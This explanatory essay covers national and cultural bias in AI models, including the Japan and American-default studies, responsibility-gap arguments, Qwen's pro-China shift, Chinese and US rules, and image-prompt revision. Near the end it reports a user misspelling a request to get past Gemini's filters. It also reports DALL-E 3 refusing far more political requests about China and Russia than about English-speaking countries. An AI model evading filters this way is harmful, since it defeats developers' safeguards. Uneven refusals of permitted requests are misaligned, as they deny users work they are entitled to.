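Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate chosen examples of good answers. To find out when the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English questions to eight downloadable models before and after post-training. On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341 and mentions of the United States from 299 to 343, but the models left many more questions unanswered before post-training. Per 100 questions answered, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

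For the OLMo models, the researchers could also test copies saved right after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows mentions per 100 questions answered.

| Model | Country | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| OLMo 3 7B | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
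| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |

The preference first becomes clear after supervised fine-tuning. But the same stage pushed OLMo 3 towards Japan and the smaller OLMo 2 mainly towards the United States, so fine-tuning does not inherently favour Japan. The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning examples or from how each model learned from them.

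The researchers showed the base models sample questions and answers to get them to choose a place, which could have affected the comparison. When they gave the finished OLMo models the same samples, the preferences for Japan and the United States largely remained, which suggests that the prompt was not the main cause. The study does not trace the preference to particular fine-tuning examples. Perhaps the people who wrote the examples found Japan a convenient illustration, or another model wrote many of them and already had the preference. Either way, the skew grew mostly after pretraining, unlike the stereotypes that OLMo 2 learned early.

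### American answers to questions from elsewhere

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose correct answer depends on the country, such as when the tax year ends. They put 44 of these to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a country, and collected the correct answers for 49 places. In languages other than English, the models' responses included the American answer 50% of the time. Some countries share the American answer, but that overlap alone would put the rate at only 26%, so the remaining 24 points are the models' American bias.

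Only some of this is error. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. Asked in Korean for "my international phone code", one model listed the codes for South Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan, which a Korean could still use. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the United States Constitution. In another 8.7%, the model gave an answer that is right in the United States and some countries where the language of the question is spoken, but wrong in others. Someone in Spain who asks for the emergency number may get 911, which works in Mexico, but Spain uses 112.

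Post-training increased the American bias in every model family the researchers compared, and this time base and post-trained models received the same prompts. Post-trained models also list more answers per question, and the increase in list length had a 0.95 correlation with the increase in bias. The measure counts any inclusion of the American answer, so a model that listed every country's answer would also score as heavily biased. Part of the increase may therefore be a side effect of longer lists, although the models consistently chose the United States when they added a country.

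The two studies can be reconciled, because a model can default to the United States on questions of fact and still favor Japan on questions about customs. Mor-Lan and colleagues found an American bias of only 7 points on questions about leisure and culture, compared with 23 to 30 points on questions about the state and about language.

### The responsibility gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary objects. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Matthias argues that neither answer works for a machine that learns:

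1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. The makers of a learning machine do not write its rules and cannot read them in the finished machine, so they cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. The people who operate the machine cannot predict this either.
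4. Nobody therefore has enough control over what the machine does, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so these cases will become more common.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

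The argument seems to fit Llama 4 even better, because intent is missing as well. Nobody at Meta is known to have wanted the model to favour Japan, and nobody seems to have foreseen it, since even researchers who studied cultural bias expected a Western bias. The model contains no readable rule about Japan that an engineer could have found and deleted.

But Matthias's argument relies heavily on machines that keep learning while they are in use. A released language model's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again, so a developer can test the same model that users will get. Matthias also considers the objection that a learning machine is statistically predictable, and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That is a good reply for the lift, where the harm is one missed meeting. But the preference for Japan is itself a statistic, and no single choice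 is the problem, so it does not matter that a developer cannot predict which country the model will choose next.

The only part of the argument that still holds is the lack of foresight. A developer can test for any skew it thinks of, but there is no end to the possible skews, such as favouring one century over another or cricket over football.

### Did developers do wrong by releasing the models?

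Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift that learns without warning buyers of its dangers. Gong (2025) proposes a general rule that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go primarily to the people who voluntarily took the step that made the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit from it. For a language model, that step is training and releasing it, and commercial developers expect to profit. The rule fits the non-profit institute behind OLMo less well, because the institute gains mainly in reputation.

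Gong's rule identifies who should bear responsibility but doesn't show that they did anything wrong. Showing that would require knowing what a careful developer would have checked. Before April 2026, a developer that tested only for Western bias would have missed the preference for Japan. But a developer doesn't need to suspect a preference for Japan to ask open questions and count the countries in the answers, and this test takes little effort.

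Skipping that test seems a small lapse for the preference for Japan, but it is much more serious for American defaults, because researchers had documented a Western bias for years and a wrong emergency number can be fatal. Outsiders cannot tell which companies ran such tests before release, so it would be premature to accuse any particular one of negligence.

### Is there a gap at all?

Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that AI creates a gap in blame, partly because some harms do not call for blame. For example, an attentive driver kills a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. The driver did not intend the harm, was not negligent or reckless, and could not have prevented it. If nobody deserves blame for the death, then having nobody to blame is not a gap.

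For other harms, Khomkhunsorn argues that Matthias demands too much control. People can have enough control to be blamed without determining everything a system does, as long as they design it, supervise it and can intervene, and its general behaviour responds to their reasons.

This is right about control. Meta could choose the fine-tuning examples, count the countries in the model's answers and train it again. But blame also requires knowledge, and Khomkhunsorn sets that condition aside because the risks of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are foreseeable. A preference for Japan was not foreseeable in that way, and Meta had little reason to think of it. Meta could still have prevented it, unlike the driver, who had no control over the pedestrian's death.

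There is still no responsibility gap, because a gap requires a harm that seems to call for blame. Few people would want to punish anyone because a chatbot chose Japan too often. Giving someone the wrong emergency number could call for blame, but developers had ample warning that models default to American answers. A gap would require a bias that is both serious and very hard to foresee, and neither study found one.

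### The comparison with implicit bias

People also have biases they did not choose. *Responsibility for implicit bias* (Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford, 2017) describes Professor P, who is active in anti-racist causes and believes she treats her students equally. Without noticing, she is a little less patient with black students and rates their work slightly lower than equally good work by white students. Like Ms. O, who turned down Mary's application, she is biased whether or not she deserves blame.

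Philosophers disagree about whether people are to blame for such biases. Neil Levy argues that Professor P is not blameworthy, because she is not properly aware of what she is doing and cannot control it by reflection. Jennifer Saul would not blame people for a bias that they are completely unaware of and that results solely from living in a sexist culture. Holroyd (2012), in an earlier article with the same title, argues that people are at least sometimes to blame for how much such biases influence their behaviour. Someone can be blameless for having a bias and still be to blame for letting it affect students' marks.

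In this comparison, the developer is in Professor P's position, since a model cannot address its own bias, but the developer has a weaker excuse. Saul's exception might cover stereotypes that a model absorbs from web text, but the preference for Japan grew mainly during the developer's own post-training. Levy's defence does not help the developer much either. Professor P cannot mark the same thousand essays twice with the names changed and no memory of the first time, but a developer can run this kind of test before anyone uses the model.

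The developer is easier to defend in another respect. Michael Brownstein argues that actions influenced by implicit bias show what a person cares about, and so can reflect badly on her. Nothing suggests that Meta's staff care especially about Japan. At most, the preference suggests that they gave little thought to which countries the model would talk about.

Robin Zheng's view is the easiest to apply to companies. She separates blame from the duty to put things right, and argues that people should fix problems their actions have caused even if those problems don't reflect badly on them. This gives a developer a reason to correct its model without settling what it should have known. Some philosophers would also avoid blame because it might make people defensive. Holroyd and colleagues report early evidence against this worry. In one experiment, blaming people for implicit racial bias did not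 increase the bias, and it strengthened their stated intention to do something about it, even six months later. Nobody has shown that companies respond the same way.

### Sharing responsibility

Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University, argues that responsibility for harm nobody intended or anticipated should be distributed. According to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, Noh holds that programmers, users, developers and AI systems themselves share a duty to address it.

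Llama 4's share of the responsibility is unclear, since somebody else would have to retrain it or instruct it to vary its examples. A user who asks one question sees one answer and cannot detect the skew. Someone who wrote a single fine-tuning example about Japan may have written a good one. Naoe (2025) has a more workable version, in which participants share responsibility unevenly, according to their roles in the network. Most of it would fall on the developer, which can examine all the examples together and retrain the model. A deployer would have a smaller share, because it could add an instruction to vary the countries.

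Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap is just the familiar problem of responsibility divided among many contributors. That may explain how many innocent examples could add up to a skewed collection, but not why nobody foresaw the effect, because a single engineer who wrote every example could have missed it too.

### Credit and blame for users

People who publish what a model writes also have responsibilities. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) argues that generative models make credit harder to earn but leave the standards for blame unchanged. A person must show effort, talent or sacrifice to deserve credit for something good, but carelessness is enough to deserve blame for something bad. Someone who types one line and publishes the result therefore earns little credit if the text is good, but can deserve full blame if it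 does harm.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees. They told 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. The post turns out to contain either useful information or harmful disinformation. In some versions Robin wrote the post by hand, and in others used an ordinary language model or one trained on Robin's earlier writing.

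On a scale from 0 to 100, using the ordinary model reduced Robin's credit for the useful post by 19 points in the United Kingdom, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. It increased blame for the harmful post by 11 points in the United Kingdom and made no significant difference in the United States or China. A programming error ruined this comparison in Singapore. With the personalised model, Robin got about as much credit as for writing by hand. These findings describe how people judge, and they support the philosophical argument only as far as those judgements are sound.

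Robin could have discovered the disinformation by reading the post properly. A preference for Japan can't be seen in one post, so a blogger who publishes a single Japanese example has not been careless. But an editor who asks a model for forty examples of customs for a school textbook and prints fifteen from Japan has been careless, because the skew is visible in the list. *Owning what one did not make* suggests that people who feel they had little influence over a text may feel less obliged to explain it, but holds that this does not excuse a publisher from checking it.

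The asymmetry does not protect or burden developers in the same way. They put enormous effort into their models and take credit for what the models can do, including abilities that nobody specifically planned, so they cannot easily disown a bias by saying it was unplanned.

### Answerability, and what changes after publication

Even if Meta deserves no blame for the preference, people can reasonably ask it what the fine-tuning examples contained, whether anyone counted countries before release and whether newer models have the same preference. Meta can honestly answer at first that it doesn't know, but it should then investigate, because it is much better placed to do so than outsiders. Khomkhunsorn worries less about missing culprits than about people who no longer regard a system's results as their own and so feel no need to explain them. That is a real danger when no employee remembers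 choosing the preference.

Developers have had less excuse for not knowing about the preference since the Japan study appeared on 23 April 2026. Saul would blame people who learn that they are likely to be biased and fail to act properly on that knowledge. A large developer that leaves the preference in its next model either knows about it or has not kept up with research on its own products. This does not make the preference intended, since the company may think a correction would cost too much. But leaving it in place is now a decision, and the company should be able to give reasons for it.

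Developers also have better tests. Mor-Lan and colleagues have published their questions and answers, and *MAPLE* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs each ambiguous question with a second country where the correct answer is different. A developer can use these pairs to check whether the model changes its answer when the country changes.

A developer that knows about a bias still has to decide how to correct it. If a model chose countries in proportion to population, India and China would supply about a third of its examples. If it gave every country an equal share, Iceland would appear as often as India. A correction can also have side effects. In the tests by Mor-Lan and colleagues, post-training reduced differences in the treatment of countries that share a language but increased the American bias. A developer could reasonably tolerate some preference for Japan, as long as it says so.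 It has no comparable excuse for giving people in Spain the wrong emergency number, because the model could ask where the user is or give the number for each country.

The editor of a school textbook has probably not read either study. If the developer knows of the preference and says nothing, the editor may reasonably assume that the model's examples are varied. Matthias pointed out that the maker of a machine passes control to its user by explaining in the operating manual what to expect. A warning in the model's documentation would do the same here, and an editor who ignored it would be responsible for the fifteen Japanese customs.

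## National favouritism after post-training: when a developer or a state may intend the slant

Meta gains nothing if its model prefers Japan, but when a Chinese model sides with China, people suspect that its developer or government wanted that result. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested whether models take their makers' side in international disputes, and whether this starts during pretraining or afterwards.

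### Asking a model which country was in the right

Bladon and Bent compared the base and post-trained versions of seven downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Three come from Western companies: Mistral 7B from France's Mistral AI, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4. The other four are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 and Zhipu's GLM 4.

The models read 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries, in English, French and Chinese. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the other country says the crew made a navigation error. Bladon and Bent filled in the country names from 28 pairs. They swapped the roles, so that China was sometimes the intruder and sometimes the country that fired, and reversed the order of the names.

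For each account, the researchers asked which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in the first answer and its opponent in the second. If it names China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. The main results use only the 31 accounts on which the models usually reversed their answers as expected. This selection may make the preferences look somewhat stronger than they are, since it keeps the accounts on which models took consistent sides. But the shifts were in the same direction when the researchers included 75 of the accounts.

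Bladon and Bent recorded the probability that a model gave to each country, rather than counting its answers, and converted them into the log-odds of favouring China. A score of 0 means no preference. If a model gives China 95% and the other country 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the score is ln 19, or about 2.94. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

In English, the base version of Qwen scored −0.15 (odds of 0.86 to 1), which is not significantly different from neutral. The post-trained version scored +2.91 (odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour), about a 21-fold increase in the odds. The table gives the English scores of all four Chinese models, with small differences due to rounding.

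| Model | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all except Yi, therefore shifted towards their maker's side. But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan and GLM finished close to neutral, and Yi leaned against China.

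The Western models favoured their makers' side only in the sense that they leaned against China. They were hardest on China when its opponent was a country such as Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and mildest when its opponent was the United States. One would expect the opposite from an American model that had learned to promote American interests.

Qwen's preference also depended on the opponent. It scored +4.39 against Japan and +4.34 against the United States, but only +1.11 against Venezuela and +0.78 against Indonesia. Among country names that Bladon and Bent invented, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, so its preference can't have come only from training text about China's conduct.

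### How reliable the result is

With only seven models, the six-to-one split could easily be chance. If each model had been equally likely to shift either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time (binomial test, p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but well over half of the total shift comes from Qwen and Mistral.

Mistral's readings are also the least reliable. The test works only if a model is likely to answer "A" or "B", and Mistral's base version gave those two answers a combined probability of 0.04%. Its post-trained version reached 9% in English and about 60% in French. This French model disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it in French (+0.45), the study's most striking result about language. Part of that difference may come from how much likelier the model was to answer "A" or "B" in French.

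The direction of Yi's shift depends on a correction for its habit of starting answers with a bracket, as in "(A)". Without the correction, Yi appears to have moved towards China, which would have made the result seven out of seven. GLM presents a different problem, because its base version already had strong preferences, which post-training reduced. Bladon and Bent suspect that the company had trained this "base" model on some instructions and answers before releasing it.

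They also asked the post-trained models to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Qwen then picked China about as often as its opponent, because it tended to choose whichever country was labelled B. The probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, but by only about 2.3 to 1. Someone reading Qwen's answers would have noticed far less bias than odds of 18 to 1 suggest. The study covered only small models, so the largest current ones may behave differently.

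### Why some studies point to pretraining and others to post-training

Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes form early in pretraining and that post-training hardly changes them. Bladon and Bent's results, and those of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues on Japan, instead point to post-training as a source of bias. These findings are compatible because they concern different biases and come from different tests.

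The Qwen 2.5 family appears in all three studies, and its results suggest that post-training can change one bias greatly while barely affecting another. In a version with 1.5 billion parameters, Yahia and colleagues found that post-training strengthened the preference for stereotyped sentences about professions by 9.7% and slightly weakened the preference for those about race. In the version with 7 billion, Bladon and Bent found that post-training raised the odds of siding with China from roughly even to 18 to 1.

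The tests also differ in method. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of two ready-made sentences, which relies on the text prediction that pretraining teaches. The other two studies made the model answer a question by choosing a country or a side. A base model was trained on text from every side of a dispute, but it has not learned to answer as one consistent speaker. Post-training teaches it to do that, so a test that depends on the model's answers will reflect what post-training has added.

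The preference for China may therefore be new, or the base model may already have had a leaning that the test could not reveal. Bladon and Bent cannot rule out a hidden leaning, but it seems less likely for Qwen, because the base model put 99.8% of its probability on "A" or "B" and still showed no preference. Itzhak and colleagues did, however, find hidden belief bias in some base models.

Pretraining text can also produce a national slant that lasts through post-training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on Chinese-language documents and then put it through standard English post-training. When asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, the model trained on 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese government answered more favourably than the original model almost 80% of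 the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted news from state-controlled media had a weaker effect in the same direction.

Such articles are common in real training data. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of documents to news that the state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. The behaviour of commercial models is consistent with training on similar text. On their project's website, Waight and colleagues report that in 75.3% of comparisons, human judges found the answer to a question about Chinese politics more favourable in Chinese than in English.

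The title of Bladon and Bent's paper is therefore too strong. Post-training also uses data, often written by other models, and their experiment does not show that human raters caused the shift. It does show, most convincingly for Qwen, that a model's verdicts on disputes can change a great deal after pretraining. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, blame both stages for another national difference, the emphasis on autonomy in Western models and on harmony in Chinese ones. The developer is responsible for both stages, since it chooses the pretraining text and runs the post-training. But if a government wrote some of that text, it also contributed to the result.

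### What a shift towards the maker's country shows about intent

Post-training could make a model favour its maker's country for several reasons. The company may have chosen this deliberately. Raters may prefer answers that match what they have read all their lives, without anyone asking them to. The company's lawyers may have warned against answers that embarrass the government. Or training for an unrelated purpose, such as politeness or the refusal of dangerous requests, may have shifted the preference as a side effect. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell from their data whether the slant was a deliberate target or a side effect, and companies disclose too little about post-training for outsiders to tell.

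The four Chinese companies work under the same national laws, and presumably many of their raters are Chinese, but only Alibaba produced a clearly pro-China model. So neither legal pressure nor the raters' shared assumptions can be enough to produce such a model. Alibaba must have done something the others did not, perhaps by accident. It also developed Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping, reportedly in coordination with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. There is no evidence that it trained Qwen on the app's articles.

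Qwen favoured China just as strongly on procedural matters, such as airspace and trade, as on politically charged ones, such as sovereignty. A company that only wanted to avoid forbidden statements would probably have produced a narrower bias. Either raters' habits or a policy of showing China in a good light whenever possible could produce a broad one.

There is also no general rule that models favour their makers' countries. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, expected to find one when they tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models. They asked the models for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and varied the nationalities of the user and the other party. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help a foreigner take power from an American than the reverse, with the odds of refusal 16% lower when the American was losing power. This does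 not refute Bladon and Bent, because refusing to help is different from judging a dispute. But the Western models in Bladon and Bent's study did not side especially strongly with the United States either.

Favouritism may be more common where a country has a well-known official position. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025), five models answered questions about four disputes in East Asia, including rival claims to islands. A model's answers leaned more towards its own country's side when that country was a party to the dispute. The test had only 64 questions. A model trained mostly on Korean text could also favour Korea without any decision by its developer.

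Some researchers have looked for signs of intent by comparing a model's answers in different languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek was more biased in English than in Chinese on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, with a bias of 40 percentage points. The paper suggests that DeepSeek's developer may have trained it to promote Chinese positions to foreigners, because Chinese training text alone should make the Chinese answers more biased. It calls this explanation speculative. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) found the reverse pattern in DeepSeek-R1. In Chinese, the model gave about 1.5 times as many answers containing propaganda as OpenAI's o3-mini-high, but in English only one answer in 1,200 contained any. In Bladon and Bent's test, Qwen favoured China less in Chinese (+1.92) than in English. The language in which a bias is stronger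 is poor evidence of what a developer wanted if it changes from one test to the next.

Better evidence would come from inside the company, such as its guidelines for raters or the examples it rewarded. Companies sometimes disclose such evidence. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. The company called the change unauthorised, which would mean that someone intended the slant but the company did not. xAI was still responsible, because it ran the chatbot and controlled who could change it.

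### Chinese and American rules on the slant of model output

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires such services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. The article also forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to models offered only abroad.

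These rules make some bias compulsory. A developer that trains a public chatbot not to question the socialist system intends that result, even if it complies reluctantly. But the rules do not require a model to side with China against Japan over an imaginary aircraft, and Article 4 also requires measures against discrimination by nationality. A cautious company might still mark down any answer that blames China, in case an official thinks it damages the country's image. That could explain Qwen's shift, but 01.AI worked under the same rules and its model shifted the other way.

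Bladon and Bent's test provides little evidence of how well the rules work, because it excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the subjects on which the rules leave a developer the least choice. These subjects did not fit because every account in the test had to make sense with any two countries in either role.

The United States has taken a different approach, setting conditions on the models its government buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to slant its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example. Developers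 must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies were still turning the order into contract terms in autumn 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, had drafted a clause for AI contracts. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of it, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The GSA incorporated some of the comments and issued the clause around 1 October, before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials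 guidance on both principles (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

The American order is much narrower than the Chinese measures. Companies that ignore the Chinese measures cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, but those that ignore the order can still sell their models to everyone except the federal government. Even so, a developer that sells one model to all its customers may change it for all of them to keep a government contract. The order is also less neutral than the name of its principle suggests, since it singles out a set of ideas that the president opposes. A developer that trained its model to avoid those ideas would be intentionally slanting it.

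The neutrality principle forbids intentional slant, so a test of a model's answers cannot prove that a developer broke it. An official who found odds of 18 to 1 in favour of some country would have to establish how they arose, and the developer has most of the evidence. A limit on the size of the slant, whatever its cause, would be easier to enforce. Slanted advice causes the same problem for an agency that relies on it whether or not anyone intended the slant.

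### Can a model carry an intended bias while intending nothing?

A school history book may favour its own country because the ministry that commissioned it wanted it to, even though the book itself has no intent. Similarly, a developer can want a model to have a certain bias and train that disposition into it, without the model having any intent of its own.

Whether anyone intended a bias depends on how the model was made. Two companies could end up with identical models, one by rewarding answers that favour its country and the other through an oversight. No test could tell the models apart, and their users would get equally skewed answers. But the company that made a mistake would probably want to correct it once someone pointed it out, while the other would have a reason to keep the bias and hide it. If the company that intended the bias advertised its model as impartial, it would be deceiving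 its customers.

Qwen's preference for China can persist without any aim behind it, even though Qwen, unlike a book that only repeats what its authors wrote, takes China's side in disputes its makers never saw. Bladon and Bent instructed it to answer as neutrally as possible whatever countries were involved. On the question of who acted more justifiably, its odds of favouring China fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, so a good part of the preference remained. But when Qwen wrote out its reasons, it picked whichever country was labelled B, which it would hardly have done if it had been trying to promote China.

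Propaganda in pretraining data is a harder case. Chinese officials scripted those articles to make readers think well of the government, and a model trained on them then describes the government favourably too. Waight and colleagues believe that this effect on language models has so far been indirect and unintentional. Perhaps no one at the ministry or the developer had thought about the model at all. Calling the bias intended would exaggerate the officials' foresight, but it is not purely accidental either, because the slant in the articles was deliberate.

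Waight and colleagues warn that governments now have a reason to exploit this route deliberately. A state could then bias a model that it neither owns nor regulates, possibly without the developer's knowledge. The source is often hard to recognise, since only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer could understandably miss some of these documents, but it would have little excuse for not looking for them now that this research has been published.

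When a law requires the slant, the state shares the responsibility. A company that would lose its home market by disobeying has a partial excuse, though it could still tell foreign users what it has done. A business outside China that builds a news service on Qwen has no such excuse, because it chose the model and can test it. Instructing the model to be neutral removes only part of the slant, so the business may have to retrain the model or choose another.

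## Image generators that rewrite the user's request: bias added after training

Hidden instructions can reduce a model's slant, as they partly did with Qwen, but they can also create one. Many commercial image generators first pass the user's request to a language model, which expands a few words into a detailed description for the image model to draw. This step, which researchers call prompt revision, helps the image model follow the request, but website and app users usually cannot read the new text or switch the step off. Any skew it adds is system bias, since the image model stays the same.

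In January 2025, Aleksandra Urman and colleagues asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia". The system rewrote the request, dropping the word "opposition". The new version described a politician with neatly combed hair, a dark suit and a conservative tie, standing in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala on a eucalyptus tree in the foreground.

The picture had to show the politician wearing something, so the suit filled a real gap in the request. Nothing in the request required the koala, and Australia's parliament is in Canberra, not Sydney. An image model that followed the revised text perfectly would still draw a koala, and anyone who saw only the picture would probably blame the image model or its training data.

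### The WORLDVIEW audit

The koala comes from *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, by Urman and colleagues. Their test set, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short requests, such as "a living room", on subjects from housing to politics. They wrote each one in English without naming a place, and then for 31 combinations of language and place, such as Italian with "in Italy" added. They sent the resulting 8,960 requests, in 15 languages, to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4, and collected the revised text.

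Their first measure, markedness, is how much the revised text changes when the request names a place. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and markedness is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 0 if the revised "living room in Italy" means the same as the revised "living room". The United States had the lowest score in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with requests in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. When a user names no country, the revised text is therefore closest to the text the systems write when the user names the United States.

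High markedness is not a fault in itself, because a living room in Finland should look different from one in Texas. Language could also distort the comparison, since the American and British requests were in English, as were the requests that named no place. But Germany had the third-lowest score, below Australia and the English requests for India, so language cannot explain the whole ranking.

The second measure, flattening, averages two shares. The first is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of a country, meaning words the system often adds for that country and seldom for others. The second is the share of the 280 requests that received at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the vocabulary is distinctive and 90% of the requests contain a top-ten word, the score is (0.20 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.55. GPT-Image's score for Finland, with requests in Swedish,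 was also 0.55. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages. In these Swiss and Nordic cases, top-ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of requests, including those about politics and advertising.

For the third measure, which produces no score, the researchers read each country's 20 most distinctive words and judged whether they matched familiar stereotypes. Finland had snow, pine and birch, Egypt had pyramids and sphinxes, and Mexico had sombreros and mariachi. DALL-E 3's words for the United States included "eagle", "picket" and "baseball", which are no less stereotyped, even though the country had one of the lowest flattening scores.

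### Does the revised text change the pictures?

An image model might draw a koala even when the prompt doesn't mention one. To isolate the effect of revision, Urman and colleagues used two image models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model the original requests and GPT-Image's revised versions, for four English-speaking settings, and kept everything else the same. Another model then described each picture. The table shows how often certain words appeared in the descriptions of Flux's pictures.

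| Country | Word | Original request | Revised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta (a long, loose shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

Only the wording of the request had changed, so the revision must have caused these increases. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original requests, though the revised text added other symbols, such as marigolds.

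The researchers also report that markedness rose in the pictures, but this is weaker evidence. In Flux, the typical rise was largest for the United States, so the measure probably also responds to added detail unrelated to culture. Revision is also not the only source of stereotypes. In the three commercial systems, on average, only 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished a country's pictures also distinguished its revised text. The rest presumably came from the image models. Outside the English-speaking settings, the researchers tested the cause only for Switzerland, where revision introduced lederhosen and fondue.

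Filters that refuse requests can also add bias. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political requests about China and 50% of those about Russia, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none, so developers can choose whether to use such a filter.

### Gemini's historical pictures

When the researchers asked DALL-E 3 for "a family", without naming a country, the revised prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. OpenAI was presumably trying to counteract image models' tendency to draw white people, but the revision made one family represent most of the world.

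A similar correction at Google failed publicly in February 2024. Early that month, Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to draw people, and users soon posted its pictures of popes and America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes a user who asked for a "1943 German Solidier", deliberately misspelled to get past the filters. Gemini drew what appeared to be Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms. It also seemed to refuse all requests for white men. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Elon Musk and other critics called Google "woke". On 22 February, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

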